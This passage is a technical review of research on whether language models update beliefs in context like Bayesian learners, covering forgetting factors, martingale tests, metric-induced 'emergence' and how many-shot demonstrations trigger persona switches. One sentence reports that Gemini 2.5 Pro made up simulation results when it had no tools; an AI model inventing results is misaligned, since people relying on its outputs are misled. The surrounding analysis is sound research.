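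Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found the same pattern with a die whose favored face changed after 50 rolls and with random numbers whose mean dropped from 2 to −2. The best λ was below 1 for every model they tested. The mismatch between a model and its best-fitting filter was typically less than 13 percent of the total error, which they take as evidence of principled updating. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the total also includes the filter's own distance from the truth, which is large for any learner just after an unannounced change.

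The two studies disagree about the role of attention. Gupta and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how much attention a group of flips received and the quality of the estimate. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B between attention to past rolls and the mismatch with the filter. But they compared successive steps of a sequence, so anything that changes steadily as the prompt grows could produce this correlation.

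Forgetting violates Bayes' rule only if the source is fixed. Someone who thinks the coin might be swapped should give recent flips more weight. Both sets of fitted factors come from sequences in which the source did change, so they can't show whether a model would forget as much in a prompt with one consistent persona.

### What forgetting would do to a switch

If a model did forget at a constant rate, the effect on a persona switch would depend on whether it also forgot its prior. Zhang and colleagues' filter weakens the whole previous belief before each update, including the prior. With two hypotheses, this multiplies the log-odds by λ and then adds γ, so after n demonstrations

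log-odds = λ^n·b + γ(1 − λ^n)/(1 − λ)

As n grows, the first term vanishes and the log-odds approach γ/(1 − λ). This ceiling is always above zero, so the switch always happens, though the final probability may be well below 1.

If only the demonstrations fade, the formula becomes

log-odds = b + γ(1 − λ^n)/(1 − λ)

Now the ceiling is b + γ/(1 − λ), which can be negative. In that case the behavior never reaches a probability of one half, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. The next table uses the earlier worked example, with a prior of 0.001 and γ = 0.5:

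| λ | Evidence limit | Switch point, prior fades | Switch point, prior fixed | Final probability, prior fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 13.8 | 13.8 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 12.9 | 14.8 | above 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 10.2 | 22.9 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8.2 | never | 0.13 |
| 0.47 | 0.9 | 2.8 | never | 0.003 |

Forgetting *speeds up* the switch if the prior fades, because the persona's low prior delays the switch. But then even irrelevant examples would push a rare persona's probability toward 0.5, which is implausible. At λ = 0.9, fifty of them would raise it from 0.001 to 0.49. A fixed prior is more believable for personas, since the prior comes from the model's weights, which do not change as the prompt grows.

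With a fixed prior, the formula rules out a switch for any behavior whose prior odds are below exp(−γ/(1 − λ)). At λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, this threshold is 1 to 148. At λ = 0.99 with the same γ, it is about 10^−22, so mild forgetting prevents almost no switches.

Total evidence has no such limit under the sublinear rule, γn^β, so every switch eventually happens. In a short prompt, though, forgetting may appear to discount evidence less than the sublinear rule does. At λ = 0.95, forgetting leaves more total evidence than square-root growth for the first 400 demonstrations, and less after that. The persona experiments stopped at 128 demonstrations, where a ceiling would be hard to distinguish from slow growth.

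Changing the order of the demonstrations distinguishes the two rules sooner. If 50 demonstrations each add 0.5 to a persona's log-odds and 50 each subtract 0.5, they cancel when all count equally. At λ = 0.95, the net effect is +8.5 if the supporting demonstrations come last and −8.5 if they come first. The sublinear rule depends only on the number of demonstrations, so by itself it predicts the same result for both orders.

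The short memory fitted to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's coin-flip predictions can't explain its persona curves. With λ = 0.47 and a fixed prior of 0.001, reaching a probability of 0.99 would require an evidence rate of at least 6.1 per demonstration, and the switch would come after one or two demonstrations, with no slow start. Either the model forgets much less when the examples are consistent, or the constant-forgetting formula is wrong for personas.

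### Predictions that drift

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the best-known direct test of the martingale property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using models that are now old, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models 50 coin flips, had them continue the sequence many times, and compared the continuations with those of an ideal Bayesian learner. When the continuations were 25 flips long, most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more common at 100 flips.

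The models did worse on other data. When they were given 100 numbers from a bell curve, the predictions of every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In a separate test with a fair coin, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with added flips than an ideal learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

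Their results rule out exact inference about a fixed source, but drift over long continuations is weaker evidence against Bayesian updating than it looks. As they point out, small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1 percent chance of losing track of the task at each flip will do so in 22 percent of 25-flip continuations and 63 percent of 100-flip continuations. A Bayesian who thought the coin might be replaced would also fail the test, because they would expect distant flips to look more like those of an average coin.

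The martingale test can also miss forgetting. Gupta and colleagues' filter passes it at any λ, even though the filter depends strongly on order. For example, with λ = 0.5 and counts of four heads and two tails, the filter predicts heads with a probability of 2/3. An invented head would move the prediction to 3/4, and an invented tail would move it to 1/2. Weighted by the filter's probabilities for heads and tails, the average is still 2/3. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference about a fixed source.

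A 2026 follow-up, *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues), instead found drift at the start of a sequence. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row and recorded the probability of each option directly from the model. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers sampled separately from the model removed most of the shift. One explanation is that the model first has to infer what kind of list it is continuing. The paper acknowledges that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

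*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same principle to written reasoning. If a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will move, something other than new evidence is driving the change. The paper uses this predictability to measure belief entrenchment.

### Good news and bad news

Bayes' rule does not give a result more weight because it is better than expected. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) tested whether Claude 1.2 does in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, where the model chose between pairs of slot machines over 96 rounds. They fitted its choices with a rule from psychology in which the expected payout moves part of the way toward each new result, with separate fractions for better and worse results. The best-fitting fraction was 0.86 for results better than expected and 0.08 for results worse than expected. If the model expected 25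 cents, a 50-cent win would raise that to 46.5 cents, while a payout of zero would lower it only to 23.

When the prompt also revealed what the unchosen machine would have paid, the pattern reversed for that machine. The pattern disappeared when the prompt said that someone else had made the choice. Seven other models, including GPT-4, also updated asymmetrically in the basic version of the task.

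This asymmetry may be consistent with Bayesian reasoning. Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to earn as much as possible in these games, which should make them approximately Bayes-optimal, and found the same asymmetries. The learning rates are inferred from choices rather than stated probabilities, so under this rule a player who has good reason to stay with a machine after one loss will appear to ignore bad news.

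For many-shot prompts, the framing matters more than the optimism. The same result had a different effect depending on who had made the choice, so an evidence rate measured with demonstrations presented as the model's own answers may not apply to demonstrations attributed to someone else.

### From random flips to a fixed pattern

The closest parallel to a sudden switch comes from an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the persona experiments, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023). The study gave versions of GPT-3.5 a sequence of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The model continued short sequences with random-looking output, but switched sharply to repeating the pattern when given more flips. When asked whether a sequence was random, it answered yes with high confidence until the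 sequence reached a length that depended on the pattern, then quickly shifted to answering no with high confidence.

They interpret the sharp S-curves as *model selection*, in which the model acts on the most probable hypothesis. The alternative, which Arora and colleagues assume, is *model averaging*, in which the model acts on a weighted average of hypotheses. In their illustration, averaging produces a gradual change.

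But averaging can also produce a fairly sharp S-curve here. Each flip that fits a fixed pattern has a probability of 1 under the pattern and one half under a fair coin, so it adds 0.69 to the log-odds of the pattern. Belief in the pattern would then rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in 6.3 flips. If the pattern started with a probability of 0.001, the rise would be centered on the tenth flip.

This makes the task unusually useful, because the evidence rate is known from the task and doesn't have to be fitted. A climb that took far fewer than six flips would count against averaging, and one that took far more would suggest that the model discounts the evidence. The calculation is only approximate for GPT-3.5, which did not model randomness as a fair coin. Like people, it avoided long runs of the same result, so a long run would be stronger evidence of a pattern for GPT-3.5 than for someone who expected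 a fair coin.

### Average behavior or algorithm?

The best argument for calling models Bayesian is based on their average accuracy. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples changes a model's predictions, and ask how much accuracy is lost as a result. After 256 examples from a biased coin or a biased four-sided die, two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction worse than an ideal Bayesian. (A bit is 0.69 units of NLL.) When eight demonstrations for general-knowledge questions were reordered, the probability of the correct answer varied with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

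After 256 examples, however, a learner that predicted the observed frequencies would do almost as well, so Chlon and colleagues also looked at short prompts. With four examples of the four-sided task, the smaller model's predictions, averaged over different orders of the examples, were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies by 0.76 bits. The model gave some probability to outcomes it hadn't seen, as a Bayesian learner would, whereas raw frequencies give them zero.

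A small average extra log loss can hide errors that matter a great deal for rare behaviors. If the correct probability is 0.001 and a model gives 0.01, the expected extra loss is just under 0.01 bits, less than any of the gaps above. But the log-odds are off by 2.3, which would move the switch point in the worked example by between four and five demonstrations. A model that predicts coin flips well on average can therefore still make large errors in the part of the curve where a persona switch begins.

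The stronger claim, about the algorithm, is that the network represents something like a prior and updates it with each example. Chlon and colleagues found partial support for this in the smaller Qwen model. They took the part of its activations that tracks the counts in one prompt and copied it into another prompt, which restored 85 to 88 percent of the difference between the two prompts' predictions. Copying random parts had almost no effect. The model therefore uses a running count, which is all a Bayesian needs to remember about a coin's past flips. But a learner that predicts raw frequencies needs the same count, so the experiment doesn't show which rule the model applies to it.

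In behavioral tests, the order of the examples changes a model's predictions, which rules out exact Bayesian inference about a fixed source. The effect appears to come from the way a transformer marks the position of each token. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each demonstration, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, although predictions became slightly worse. The tests can't settle whether the model is better described as following Bayes' rule imperfectly or as only resembling it, since its results depend on irrelevant positions.

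A model can also apply Bayes' rule explicitly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models an invented world with eight classes of protein, the prior for each class and the probabilities of every experimental result. Models that had to immediately state their updated probabilities ended with a chance of identifying the right protein at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. Three recent open models gave nearly exact answers when they could reason first. On a version of the task with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it had no tools, but wrote and ran a correct simulation when it could use Python.

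Those models literally applied Bayes' rule, but only because they wrote out the calculation. In the yes/no persona experiments, researchers read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, before the model can reason in writing. There is good evidence that average predictions in these experiments respond to examples approximately as Bayes' rule requires, but it is still a hypothesis that the computation producing a persona switch is Bayesian.

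## Could the switch be a real discontinuity that averages hide?

A model can break Bayes' rule and still change gradually, so the tests with coins and dice don't settle what happens on a single prompt as it passes its switch point. The persona curves don't settle it either, because each point is an average over a hundred prompts. A switch that looks sudden could be any of these:

- a gradual rise in probability that looks sudden because the researcher records only whether it has passed a threshold
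- a steep rise in the probability itself, while the log-odds behind it move at a steady or slowly changing pace
- an abrupt reorganization inside the model, in which one more demonstration shifts the activations into a very different arrangement and the log-odds jump

The Bayesian account describes the steep rise, but if the model acts only on its most probable hypothesis, as in model selection, behavior could jump even while belief rises smoothly. The threshold would then be inside the model, so changing the metric would not remove it.

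### When the metric creates the jump

The best-known argument that metrics create sudden changes concerns model size rather than prompt length. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the models improve smoothly and the scoring makes the improvement look abrupt.

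Suppose the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly with model size. If an L-token answer earns credit only when every token is right, the score is roughly p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the score from 0.08 to 0.33 to 0.77. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls from 2 to 1 to 0.25, with no sudden drop.

GPT-3 models behaved this way on arithmetic. Their accuracy seemed to jump on answers of four or five digits, but the same outputs improved smoothly when Schaeffer and colleagues counted the errors in each answer instead. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. The researchers also found that two metrics accounted for over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. One metric requires an exact match, and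 the other gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability.

Both kinds of scoring can also create jumps as demonstrations accumulate. In a 2023 coin-flip study, Bigelow and colleagues measured the total probability GPT-3.5 gave to six-flip continuations that fit the pattern. If the probability of each fitting flip rises from 70 to 90 percent, the probability of six in a row rises from 12 to 53 percent, so this measure exaggerates the change. It can't explain all of the sharpness, because GPT-3.5 also switched quickly when it only had to judge whether a sequence was random, a task scored by the probability of a single word.

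The persona curves also use the probability of a single word, with no threshold, so the metric argument doesn't explain them away. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous measures such as the Brier score, which for a yes/no question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct answer. In the worked example with a prior of 0.001 and γ = 0.5, the score would be 0.998 with no demonstrations, 0.98 after 5, 0.76 after 10, 0.23 after 14 and 0.01 after 18. These scores still follow an S-curve, and only the log-odds follow a straight line.

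Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists don't think the metric argument fully dispels the idea of emergence. An abrupt metric can also still matter when a smooth one is available. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and someone who relies on a model's answers cares when the most likely answer changes, even if the probabilities changed smoothly.

The number of demonstrations is easier to vary in small steps than model size. Schaeffer and colleagues had only four GPT-3 models to query, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and checking what happens between two sizes means training another model. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can test every value of n.

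### When the average hides the jump

According to the 2023 coin-flip study, sudden changes may be common during in-context learning but go unnoticed because most researchers average over many samples.

Take ten invented prompts. In each, the probability of the fitting answer is 0 until a certain demonstration and 1 from then on. The jumps come at demonstrations 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 and 21. The next table compares their average with the smooth curve from the worked example:

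| Demonstrations | Prompts that have jumped | Average probability | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 22 | 10 | 1 | 0.98 |

The two never differ by more than 0.06, even though the probability on each prompt is always either 0 or 1. The match could be even closer with a hundred prompts. A formula for gradual accumulation can therefore fit the average almost perfectly even when every prompt switches abruptly.

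Averaging could be hiding jumps in the persona experiments, where Bigelow and colleagues found that their belief dynamics formula fits averages better than raw data. They compare this with people, whose individual judgments can be poor even when the average over many people, or over repeated answers from one person, is close to optimal. That comparison may be right, but a collection of jumps would produce the same result, and the high correlations they report can't rule them out. Averaging only makes a climb more gradual, so it wouldn't make a gradual climb look like a jump.

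Averages can also hide prompts that never switch. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) examines prompts that repeatedly assert an answer. For some questions the model's prediction eventually flips, and for others it never does, however often the assertion appears. Repeating an assertion isn't the same as adding new demonstrations, but demonstrations could produce a similar split. An average that levels off at 0.7 might mean that every prompt reaches 0.7, or that 70 percent of prompts switch completely and the rest never do.

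A simple count would distinguish jumps from gradual climbs. The count is the share of prompts whose probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9 at each n, summed across all n. This total is the average number of demonstrations a prompt takes to climb through that range, regardless of where it switches. It is zero for the ten invented prompts and would be about 9 if every prompt followed the smooth curve. Calculating it requires only the individual probabilities behind the published averages, plus measurements at any values of n that the study skipped. Ambiguous questions, on which the probability settles in the middle, would inflate the total and need separate treatment.

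### Do representations reorganize suddenly?

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim of a sudden internal change. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a 4 × 4 grid and took a random walk across it, writing down each word they reached. They then had Llama-3.1-8B predict the next word in the list, which had to be a neighbor of the last one on the grid.

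They measured behavior as the total probability that the model gave to valid neighbors. To measure the representation, they averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens. They then calculated the *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of the squared distances between the averages for words that are neighbors on the grid. A low energy means that grid neighbors are also close in the model's activations. With a long enough walk, a two-dimensional plot of the averages looked like the grid.

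The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues describe this as a sudden reorganization that allows the model to do the task. But their accuracy curves rise slowly and then more steeply, which is a change in slope, not a jump. They located the change by fitting two straight lines against the logarithm of the walk's length. Such a fit will find a corner even in a smooth curve, so a smooth S-curve would be a useful comparison. The 50-token average would also blur any change that happened in a single step.

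The break came later on larger grids, following a power law. To explain this, Park and colleagues suggest an analogy with percolation, in which links form at random between isolated points until, at a critical density, a large cluster emerges. The cluster then grows continuously, so even this explanation doesn't involve a jump. They call the analogy loose. It also has a problem on the grid, because the links that a random walk has followed always form one connected piece, leaving no separate clusters to join unless the model misses or forgets some links.

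*Belief or Circuitry?* repeated the task with a ring of 16 words and found a different order of events. Near the behavioral switch, at about 200 tokens, the ring was only partly visible in the activations, but it was clear by 1,400 tokens. This suggests that the representation kept changing well after the behavior switched, although two snapshots aren't enough to tell how smoothly it changed. The paper's energy measure doesn't support this reading. It should fall as the match improves, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828, and that change is smaller than the reported spread of 0.076.

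Prompts that mixed the two layouts are more informative. When half of the text came from a grid and half from a ring, using the same 16 words, the activations contained both layouts at once, in perpendicular directions. A model that had to drop one layout before adopting another would not show this. The model also switched to the grid later as the share of ring text grew. Simple copying would be delayed in the same way, because more ring text leaves fewer grid steps to copy from, although the paper treats the delay as evidence against copying.

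### Does the new arrangement cause the behavior?

A sudden change in the representation would explain a sudden change in behavior only if the model used that representation to choose its answer. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 ICLR blog post by Arditi, argues that the model mostly doesn't. An induction circuit is a group of attention heads that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. On a random walk, this rule always gives a valid neighbor.

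Arditi switched off selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. With all heads active, accuracy reached about 90 percent. Switching off 32 random heads lowered it to about 85 percent. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered it to about 40 percent, but the grid stayed visible in the activations. Switching off the 32 heads that attend most strongly to the previous token lowered it to about 30 percent and disrupted the grid.

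A toy calculation suggests where the grid comes from. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random list of numbers, then added the average of its neighbors' lists. A plot of the results showed a clear grid. Heads that copy information from the previous token would do something similar, because on a random walk the previous word is always a neighbor. The post does not explain why the grid appears only late in the text, even though these heads are active from the start.

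*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) found that the arrangement does contribute. Deleting the three directions in which the grid appeared cut accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Combining this with the removal of 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 28 to 20 percent, close to the 18.8 percent expected by chance. The representation therefore seems to be one of several things the answer depends on. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models often can't use such arrangements flexibly, even after the arrangements have formed.

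These studies make it less likely that a single reorganization produces the change in behavior on this task. They are weaker evidence about personas, because the model learns new links between words from a random walk, whereas a persona prompt probably brings out something the model learned in training.

### Competing algorithms and gradual paths

A model might also switch between algorithms without a visible change in overall performance. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before it. Four algorithms could account for the networks' predictions. Each algorithm either retrieved the most relevant chains from training or worked out the pattern from the prompt alone, and used the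 frequency of either single states or pairs of states.

A weighted mixture of the four algorithms reproduced the predictions almost perfectly. During training, a shift in the weights from one algorithm to another could cause a sudden change in the error on unfamiliar chains even as the error on familiar chains fell smoothly. So a smooth curve on one test doesn't rule out an abrupt change on another.

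The detailed results track these weights over training steps, while the network is changing. The paper also reports transitions as the prompt grows, some of them sharp, but its main evidence concerns predictions rather than activations. A switch between algorithms can still fit the Bayesian account, because, as Park and colleagues point out, retrieval and working out the pattern are both forms of Bayesian inference with different priors.

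In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) took the closest look at large language models' beliefs on single texts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict the ratings from the model's activations. The probes predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, using activations from the story alone, before any question about emotions.

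As the model read a story, its ratings and activations both followed what the researchers call relatively smooth paths through a low-dimensional space. Each path came from a single story, so averaging over texts can't explain the smoothness. Averaging within each rating might, because a rating is the mean of the numbers 0 to 10 weighted by the model's probabilities, and a mean of 5 could come from certainty about 5 or from an even split between 0 and 10. The stories also don't supply repeated evidence for one unlikely hypothesis, so the study shows that gradual change is possible on a single text, but not that persona switches are gradual.

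Attention's averaging is one reason to expect small steps late in a long prompt. If an attention head gives n demonstrations equal weight, adding another moves their average only 1/(n + 1) of the way toward the new one. A jump at the hundredth demonstration would require later layers to amplify a small change, or attention to concentrate on a few demonstrations. Transformers can do both, so averaging makes a jump less likely but doesn't rule it out.

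### Tests that would separate the possibilities

The single-question curves described earlier as a test of the power laws would also be the most direct test of whether the switch is a real discontinuity. If evidence accumulates steadily, each demonstration in a series should move the log-odds by about as much before the switch as during it. If the model reorganizes instead, one demonstration would move them far more than the others, perhaps from −4 to 4.

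A large step could also mean that one demonstration was unusually informative. A researcher could check by moving that demonstration elsewhere in the series. If the jump moves with it, that demonstration caused it. If the jump stays at the same n, the number of demonstrations matters more than their content.

Testing every value of n would also help, because the persona study left gaps between the larger values, and a jump inside a gap looks the same as a gradual climb across it. Weaker demonstrations, such as mild statements that a nihilist and an ordinary person would answer almost alike, would give even finer steps. If each adds 0.1 to the log-odds instead of 0.5, the climb in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 should take 44 demonstrations instead of 9. A jump between two such weak demonstrations would be hard to explain as steady evidence accumulation.

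Lowering the prior, for example by steering against the persona, should delay the switch whether it is gradual or abrupt. If the evidence per demonstration is constant, a gradual climb should take as many demonstrations as before, by the width formula, while an abrupt switch would still take one step.

This test is harder to interpret when applied to averages. Suppose the ten invented prompts jump at different points because their demonstrations differ in strength. Doubling the prior log-odds would then double every jump point, and the average would take 18 demonstrations instead of 9 to climb from 0.1 to 0.9. An average of smooth curves with different evidence rates would widen in much the same way, so the widening shows that the prompts differ but doesn't show whether they jump.

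Finally, a reorganization might be hard to reverse. Physicists call this *hysteresis*, meaning that a system's state depends on its history, as when iron stays magnetized after the magnet is removed. In the Hitler experiments, contrary examples slowed the switch, which is consistent with both accounts. A test for hysteresis would add contrary examples *after* the switch and compare the result with that of the opposite order.

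Suppose that 20 demonstrations each add 0.5 to the log-odds and 10 contrary ones each subtract 0.5, again starting from 0.001. These are the predicted probabilities at the end of the prompt:

| Order | Steady evidence | Recent examples count more | First switch locks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 supporting, then 10 contrary | 0.13 | Lower | Stays high |
| 10 contrary, then 20 supporting | 0.13 | Higher | 0.13 |

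The probability reaches 0.96 before the contrary examples begin in the first order, but never passes one half in the second. Locking in would therefore raise the final probability in the first order relative to the second, while favoring recent examples would lower it. A contrary answer may carry more or less evidence than a supporting one, so the exact value of 0.13 matters less than whether the two orders agree.
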